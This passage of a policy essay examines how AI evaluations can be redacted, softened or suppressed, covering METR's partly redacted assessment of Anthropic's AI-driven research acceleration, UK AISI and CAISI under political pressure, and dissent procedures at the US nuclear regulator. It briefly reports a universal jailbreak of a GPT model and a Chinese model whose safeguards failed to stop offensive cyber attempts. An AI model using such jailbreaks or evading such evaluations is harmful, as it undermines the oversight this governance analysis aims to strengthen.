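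Governments instead have a say over who writes the panel's report. The UN Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. This gives the panel a broader mandate than a chair picked by one country would have, and no government can hold up the wording of a sentence. But experts who want a second term have some reason not to offend the governments that vote on it, and comparing drafts wouldn't reveal that influence.

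The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could add footnotes of dissent and amend the wording of the annual report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. With the 107 governments in Berlin, removing the income figures would have taken 72 votes, and Raman names only 15 governments that objected. This rule would end single-country vetoes while still giving governments a say in the text. It would also let a large enough majority overrule the scientists, unless they could refuse unsupported changes, as IPCC authors can in practice.

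## Whether readers can judge an AI evaluation with parts removed

Governments deleted figures from the Berlin summary, but anyone could still look them up in the full climate report. When a developer redacts an AI evaluation, the public has no full version to consult, only the remaining text and whatever the evaluator may tell them about the gaps.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the hardest test so far of whether readers can judge an evaluation with parts removed. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders may have less and less time to find problems before a more capable model arrives. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

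### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI, and the computing power used for training. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

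Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got better access than it had expected, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR mentioned it.

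### How METR reached its estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and said this estimate was also substantially uncertain.

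The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that in METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

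The confidence interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR thought most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the index could therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR thought a doubling was likely, but that view probably depends a good deal on evidence it could not publish.

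METR could also publish some of what staff had told it. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because an idea could take a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

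A 12-fold gain for individuals can amount to only a doubling for the company. Suppose an experiment takes 12 days to program and another 10 to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the total falls from 22 days to 11.

### What Anthropic removed

METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. It said the table and its notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

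With a list like this, readers can tell which conclusions they have to take most on trust. They can see some of the evidence about how fast Anthropic's models have been improving, and can decide how much weight to give a benchmark index. They have less evidence about whether the acceleration will continue. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of METR's central conclusions is that nobody has observed a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. The conclusion with the largest consequences for policy therefore seems to have the least published evidence behind it.

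Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to show, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers can't infer from Anthropic's motives whether that evidence strengthens the argument, because the company might want to look fast to investors and slow to regulators.

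Anthropic's reaction helps readers judge the evaluation a little. In the letter to the House of Commons committee, White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of them matched his own. Both can see everything METR saw, so METR probably didn't badly misread the data. But Anthropic had little reason to object, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

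Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help its rivals speed up. This is a better reason than most commercial ones, because if the worry is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing ways to advance it faster would make things worse. But Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that it reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

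METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. In March, METR (2026) had gone further, reading an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessing the redactions. In November it said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers shouldn't assume that METR thought every redaction was justified.

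### Which terms applied

METR states at the top of its November assessment that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", as it could in the review that METR published the same day. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced narrower redaction rights for its embedded evaluators, but these did not cover the assessment.

Timing probably explains the difference, because METR started work two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms. Those terms might not have prevented the removal of much of the evidence anyway, because Anthropic still decides what fits its categories, and estimates of algorithmic progress would very likely have qualified for removal.

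### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written itself, covering February to July. In the public version, a 186-page document published on 14 August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

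A research project that would take 12 months without AI would take about six months and three days at a speed-up of 1.97, and six months at a speed-up of 2.

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wording | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Just below two, more likely too high than too low, but plausibly above two |
| What a reader might expect | Perhaps eight months, if they guess a speed-up of 1.5 | A little over six months, or somewhat longer |
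| Could it take less than six months? | No | Yes |

People who read the public version came away with roughly what is in the first column. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's research was significantly faster but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader interested in cybersecurity noticed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but "with noticeably less conviction", partly because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A careful reader could see that Anthropic was less sure than before, but not how close it thought its research was to moving twice as fast.

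The public sentence was not false, since the private central estimate was also below two. It may have remained true in October. If models were improving twice as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. This comparison is rough because METR measured how fast models improved, while Anthropic described how fast its research progressed.

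The public version left out uncertainty, which made the text more reassuring. Philip Cooney had made climate findings less alarming by adding uncertainty to them. Nothing public shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and people often drop qualifications when they shorten a text, but this qualification concerned the figure that the company had chosen to compare itself with.

The wording also bears on whether Anthropic should already have been treating its models as more dangerous. METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold fits the private wording much better than the public wording. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further. After reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

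In August, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described the public version as moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers could not test that presumption until METR published its comparison nearly 12 weeks later. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR quote the private wording, which it had the right to redact from METR's review.

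### Criticism that survived publication

METR had published harsher criticism of Anthropic in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how the questions were framed, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. This small mistake made the result look more reassuring, and one answer can matter in a small survey.

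METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could also be dangerous if it greatly sped up research while people still did part of it. METR's November assessment described much the same situation, with AI mainly helping researchers rather than replacing them.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the February report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

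METR published two versions of this review. The original covered Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the updated one accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the original to readers, and an appendix explained how the two differed. Publishing both versions takes little extra work and lets a developer fix its mistakes without hiding that it made them. In 2025, by contrast, readers learned only how many issues METR listed before and after Anthropic rewrote its report.

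The May review is good evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticise a company that gives it confidential material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic shared, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey questions. But most of the criticism concerned the reasoning in a public document, which readers could check for themselves, and METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. The November comparison of the two August versions is stronger evidence, because it required METR to quote text that Anthropic had kept private.

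### What a clean redaction statement can leave out

A redaction statement can be accurate and still give readers too much confidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which came out in May 2026, shows how. For this pilot, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It worked in four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
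2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a joint public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR showed them the draft to notify them, and made only minor edits in response, to correct errors or add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because companies had previously required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

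At the top of its summary, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective call. The companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR neither qualified its statement to account for them nor marked where they had been. Many readers would take the statement to mean that little was missing, and those judging how well the claims held up might have wanted the details.

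The companies' right to withdraw silently could have misled readers more. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left after seeing an alarming private report, METR would have published the same report on the remaining four, and its redaction statement would still have been true. The statement also didn't cover the unflattering claims that METR admitted leaving out, because METR had omitted those itself.

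METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what evaluators and the public should learn. The table in its November assessment was a step in that direction because it described the important missing evidence. In May, readers had mostly had to rely on METR's decision about what was worth mentioning.

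### What another reader of the full text could add

Readers can learn from a good redaction statement that a developer removed evidence, what kind of evidence it was, and which conclusions depended on it, but not whether the evaluator interpreted that evidence well. This gap is serious because, as Cotra argues, the field has no settled methods for measuring the most important risks. METR is candid about its uncertainty, but the public has to trust its assessment of its own judgement.

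To help with that, Anthropic could give a second team of evaluators the same private evidence and have it record its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the second team also arrived at about two, readers would know the figure didn't depend on one group's judgement. If it arrived at 1.3, they would know the hidden evidence supported a wide range of views. Either way, Anthropic would have to reveal little more than a number. The second team could well disagree, since METR's own team was not unanimous.

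According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That is some reason to think the team did not simply find what it was looking for, but it is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

A second team would not help if Anthropic withheld the same evidence from both. Someone would need the legal power to demand documents. A regulator with this power could have insisted on the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped. It could also have compared the public and private versions of the August report before publication, which might have kept the misleading phrase out of the public version. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should see METR's full report, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

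Outsiders can collect some evidence without a developer's permission. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of publicly available models. They found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer can't redact tests like these, but they don't cover the models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, could explain the scores of the company's public models without any lasting change in the rate of progress. In his view, only the scores of the unreleased models ruled that explanation out.

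The legislation Anthropic proposes would make access to the full evidence more important. In the letter to the Commons committee, White pointed out that Amodei had just called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To enforce such a limit, an authority would have to measure how fast AI was improving itself at each company. METR has just tried to measure this at Anthropic, and the authority would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

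## Whether government AI evaluators can be protected from political control

A government can also employ its own evaluators. Lawmakers could give them the power to demand evidence, and developers could not replace them with more agreeable ones. But they would work for a department, and the politician in charge of it might want them to report good news about AI, or to report nothing.

The two leading government evaluators, CAISI and UK AISI, do not yet have the power to demand anything. Both had almost no legal protection in 2026, but their experiences that year were very different.

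### Who directs and pays the two institutes

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it new tasks. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes him as saying that people had used "censorship and regulations" against innovators "under the guise of national security". NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests", which is an unusual task for a measurement body.

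UK AISI is part of Britain's technology department, and a minister can change its remit without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle did so in February 2025, when he replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department also promotes the industry that UK AISI tests, and it signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The US Commerce Department, which exists to encourage economic growth, likewise promotes the industry that its own evaluator tests.

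| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule it | The Commerce secretary and the White House | The technology secretary and the prime minister |
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Law setting out its duties | None | None |
| Access to models | Developers volunteer it | Developers volunteer it |
| Publication in 2026 | Mostly stopped in June | Continued, with selected results |

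The British figure is inferred from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also counts the loan, puts the British institute at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

In 2024, UK AISI said it would publish a selection of its results and leave out proprietary or sensitive material. But it does publish findings that developers would rather it didn't. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the public also learned that the institute had been unable to verify the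 final version, so readers knew they had only OpenAI's word for the fix.

Transformer reported in July that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The comparison still suggests that the British institute's freedom comes from ministers who tolerate its reports and pay for good staff, since it has no more legal protection than CAISI. Britain may also find it easier than the United States does to publicise flaws in American products.

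### The unpublished red-teaming study

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, an exercise known as *red teaming*, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in such tests. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 *WIRED* report. NIST never published the results.

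*WIRED*'s sources said that NIST had held back this and other AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One of them said that publishing had already become very difficult under Biden. If they are right, officials held the documents back without an order from the new administration, because they guessed what it would dislike. The sources were mostly anonymous, and it is hard to prove why an agency didn't publish something. NIST (2025) did publish a report that November on the pilot stage of the same testing programme, so the change of government did not suppress all of the programme's work.

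The participants had used NIST's own guide to AI risks and, according to *WIRED*, found some of its categories too vague to apply. Without the delay, other organisations using the guide could have learned from this sooner.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Mitchell gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department changed its plans while Burns was still settling in. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and left in July. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports only that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation. NIST's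 director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held the post in November.

On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

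A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The reason given, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, was growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing and sharing results inside the government.

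The objections came from both parties. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that open findings help other researchers. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

The pause had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The exception was defensible because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, and people needed a warning. But if a government publishes the flaws of foreign models and not those of domestic ones, readers get a slanted picture even when every report is accurate. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped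 reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would have the evaluators reporting to one of the men who had told them to stop publishing.

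Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that moving there might bring CAISI prominence and money. They have a point, because CAISI had little influence where it was. In June it tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government forced the model off the market, but the tests seem to have mattered little to that decision, which Transformer found came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. The move might help evaluators persuade officials, but it makes them less able to tell the public anything those officials dislike.

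### The testing framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. On 4 August they went through a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that nobody else would see it, and that it was unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that this could hurt the government's own plans, because companies that had not attended the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

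The administration finalised the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released it on 10 September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exceptions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents in early November.

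Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. NIST (2026) reports that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or missing safeguards, and that its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has the same reasons as a private evaluator to withhold attack methods and trade secrets.

These reasons for secrecy apply to prompts, methods of attack and details of how a model works, but hardly to the rules of the process, such as who runs the tests, how long testers have and who decides what to publish. The developers taking part have already read the framework, so secrecy mainly keeps it from everyone else. This weakens an argument the government could make, that publishing a danger threshold would let developers tune a model to fall just below it. Even OpenAI published excerpts from its restrictive 2025 contracts.

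### Scientific integrity policies

American officials tried to curb political editing after the Bush administration changed climate reports. In March 2009 President Obama wrote in a memorandum that political officials "should not suppress or alter scientific or technological findings". His science adviser issued guidance in 2010, and federal agencies then wrote their own policies. In January 2023 the Biden administration issued a government-wide framework that gave all agencies one definition of scientific integrity and a model policy. The administration also told agencies to appoint officials to handle complaints.

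An integrity policy can lead to a public finding against a senior official, but the official may face few consequences. In September 2019 NOAA, the Commerce Department's weather and oceans agency, put out an unsigned statement criticising forecasters in Alabama who had contradicted President Trump's mistaken claim that Hurricane Dorian threatened the state. An outside panel concluded in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. Trump later chose him to run the agency.

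In May 2025, Trump replaced the 2023 framework with an order on "Gold Standard Science", which calls for government science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Supporters such as Kratsios see it as an answer to failed replications and falling public trust. The order cites cases where the administration believes agencies relied on implausible worst-case assumptions, including in climate projections.

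Thousands signed an open letter against the order because of who enforces it, though few scientists object to the list itself. Each agency head picks a senior appointee to judge alleged violations, and the appointee can have scientific information "corrected". The order also undid much of the work under the 2023 framework by restoring the integrity policies of January 2021 until agencies wrote new ones. Critics expect appointees to treat ordinary uncertainty as a violation. Philip Cooney's edits to the climate plan show that this worry is realistic, since nearly every honest finding contains some uncertainty that an official could exaggerate.

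The order could also be read as supporting publication of CAISI's tests, because it tells agencies to release the data and conclusions behind science that substantially affects public policy or private decisions, with some exceptions. Results on whether a widely used model can hack a network seem to qualify. But the people who decide whether an exception applies work for the president who wants the tests kept quiet. All of these policies have that weakness, and a president can revoke any of them.

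### Release dates set in advance

Official statistics have a simpler protection. Under a directive the White House budget office issued in 1985, agencies that produce major economic figures announce their release dates in advance. Because the dates are chosen before anyone knows the figures, the choice can't depend on them, and a missed release is easy to notice. The president's economic advisers can see the figures shortly before publication, and other officials have to wait before commenting on them.

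Early access to official statistics still causes problems. In June 2018 Trump, who had seen the monthly jobs figures the night before, wrote on Twitter more than an hour before their release that he was looking forward to them. Traders correctly took this as a sign that the figures were good. British rules limit ministers' early access to 24 hours, and in July 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped giving early access to its own figures.

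AI models don't arrive monthly, but an institute could tie its reports to a model's release. In the invented cyberattack case, suppose the developer hands over the model on 1 March and launches it on 31 March:

1. On 1 March the institute makes a sealed entry in a register, with the scope of the tests and the score that would count as failure.
2. The entry becomes public at launch, and readers learn that a report is due by 14 April.
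3. The minister sees the final text on 13 April and can prepare a response, but can't change the report.
4. If a security official removes something, the report carries a notice with the official's name, the ground for removal and a date for reviewing it.

A minister who wanted to suppress the finding "14 of 20 attack tasks" would have to do so publicly. The institute would still need the developer's consent to publish, unless the access agreement or a law already allowed publication.

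### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The bureau revises its figures every month because some employers answer its survey late, but these revisions were unusually large. Within hours President Trump called the numbers rigged, without giving evidence, and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the president wanted his own people there to make the figures more reliable.

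The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term. But by law the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", so the fixed term gave her almost no protection.

The rules protected the figures much better. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, explained that the commissioner sees the numbers only after staff have finished them. On 5 September, under an acting commissioner, the bureau published its next report on schedule. It showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. Four days later, the bureau published a preliminary estimate that it had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000. Staff probably would not have published either the report or the estimate if they had given in to the president.

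Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September after senators raised doubts about it. The need for Senate confirmation therefore gave the bureau some protection that the fixed term had not.

A dismissal's effect on later work is harder to see. The next commissioner knows the last one was dismissed, and could drop a survey or change a method without altering any figures. People may also stop believing accurate figures, particularly favorable ones.

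CAISI would be in a weaker position in a similar dispute. It has no announced schedule that would expose a missing report, and its director doesn't need confirmation. A director who wanted to soften an AI evaluation would also have more room to do so, because it rests on a few people's judgement about a new system, whereas the jobs figures come from a monthly survey with a known method.

### Which protections need a law

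| Protection | What officials can do now | What only a law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on altering findings | Adopt an integrity policy | A ban that the next president can't revoke |
| Release dates and limits on early access | Announce both | Rules that bind the next secretary |
| Duty to publish | Promise to publish | An obligation that a court can enforce |
| Secure director | Choose someone independent | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons |
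| Access to models | Ask developers | The power to demand it |

In the United States, protection from dismissal is the least certain of these, even when it is written into law. Congress allowed presidents to remove members of the transportation safety board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump still dismissed its vice chair in May 2025. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the consumer finance bureau, who had broad powers over companies. It did not rule out protecting lower-ranking officials with limited duties. The head of a testing center that can't regulate anyone seems closer to that group, though the court has been sympathetic to presidents who want more control.

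A duty to publish has a stronger basis. A 2018 law already requires statistical agencies to produce and publish timely, objective statistics, but no comparable law covers CAISI or UK AISI. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without depending on developers' voluntary cooperation, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish the results.

The bill that has got furthest in Congress would not change this. The House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. It would write CAISI into law and, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. Transformer argues that such a law would at least help to insulate CAISI from political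 influence. It would be harder to abolish, but the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) leaves its findings exposed in three ways:

- Under the heading "Optional publication", the director may release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". By contrast, the director has to publish any standards and guidelines.
- The Commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.
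- Officials may not make public any information a developer has provided unless the developer consents.

The consent clause could matter most because it could give developers something close to a veto, backed by federal law, over what CAISI publishes. The clause may not cover test scores, which are CAISI's own work. But findings often depend on logs or a version of the model that only the developer could supply, and a cautious director would ask the developer's permission before publishing them.

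Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish reports on their models' risks and hire licensed auditors, with CAISI in charge of the licensing. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that the Commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director under this bill too.

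Congress could require CAISI to publish by changing "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, replacing the director's discretion with a short list of exceptions, and adding a deadline. The deadline matters because American courts can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but they rarely overrule a choice the law leaves to the agency. For example, a 1990 law sets a deadline for each national climate assessment. When the George W. Bush administration missed one, environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge ordered the administration to produce the assessment. It was published the following May.

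## Whether dissent channels correct altered findings

A *dissent channel* gives the staff who drafted a report a protected way to record or publish their disagreement with the official version. In principle, it could reveal what editing removed, because the staff can tell whether someone softened their conclusions. A court can order an agency to publish a report, but it usually can't detect such changes.

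In the invented cyberattack case, suppose the head of the evaluator's team gives in to the developer and drops the sentence about the 14 successful attacks. One of the testers objects. Her options differ mainly in who gets to hear her:

- She can put a memo in the evaluator's own files. Colleagues can read it, and so can anyone who later obtains the files, but readers of the report can't.
- She can ask the evaluator to print her objection beside the finding, so that readers learn what the testers disagreed about.
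- She can report the omission to an outside authority, such as a regulator, which may be able to demand the draft.
- She can resign and say why. This may reach the most people, but she gives up her access, and a confidentiality agreement may still stop her from revealing the score.

### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has detailed rules for recording dissent and sometimes publishes it. Its staff sign off, or *concur*, on a draft before a manager issues it. An employee who objects can file a *non-concurrence*, which under the directive from the NRC (2020) works like this:

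1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, she fills in a form with her reasons and the alternative she proposes. She also marks whether she wants a written reply and whether managers should consider making the form public.
2. Her supervisor adds comments and may join the dissent.
3. A senior manager, normally the one above the person who will sign the document, oversees the review. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, then writes down what the agency changed and why it rejected the rest.
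4. The form goes to everyone who has to sign off on the document. Colleagues who had already agreed to it can change their minds.
5. Except in rare cases, nobody can issue the document until the review is complete.

The fourth step lets a dissenter persuade colleagues before the document is published. But managers decide whether the document mentions her objection and whether the public sees the non-concurrence form. The NRC's commissioners are better informed than the public, because a document sent to them must have the form attached. In one paper on reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view raised in a non-concurrence.

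Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee who disagrees can file a *differing professional opinion*. The NRC (2023) directive gives these steps:

1. Filing: the employee explains which position she disputes and what could happen if the agency keeps it. A programme manager screens the filing within 10 business days.
2. Panel: three people normally review it, including one the employee has nominated. The chair can't be her supervisor, and members should, if possible, have had no part in forming the disputed position.
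3. Report: the panel interviews people, checks records and reports within 75 business days. Its conclusions bind nobody.
4. Decision: the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides within 30 business days and gives reasons.
5. Appeal: she has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Their decision is final.
6. Publication: she can ask for the file to become public, but the manager who decided the case has the last word on what to release.

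The agency's deadlines were goals of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal. With the 15 days for filing the appeal, a dispute that met every goal could last 227 business days, or about 45 weeks.

The official whose office took the disputed position rules on the objection and then decides how much of the file outsiders see, which is an obvious weakness. The panel offsets this a little, because the official has to respond to a written report by people who mostly had no stake in the original decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a 2017 case in which staff objected to the agency's approval of requests from a reactor's owner. The panel reported on 5 June, the director decided on 28 June, and on 21 July the NRC published the objections, the panel's report and the decision. Anyone could then compare the panel's conclusions with the director's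 decision.

The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that dissenters can name only one of at least three panel members, so they never have a sympathetic majority. That seems accurate to me but a weak criticism, since a panel packed by the dissenter would be no more impartial than one packed by management.

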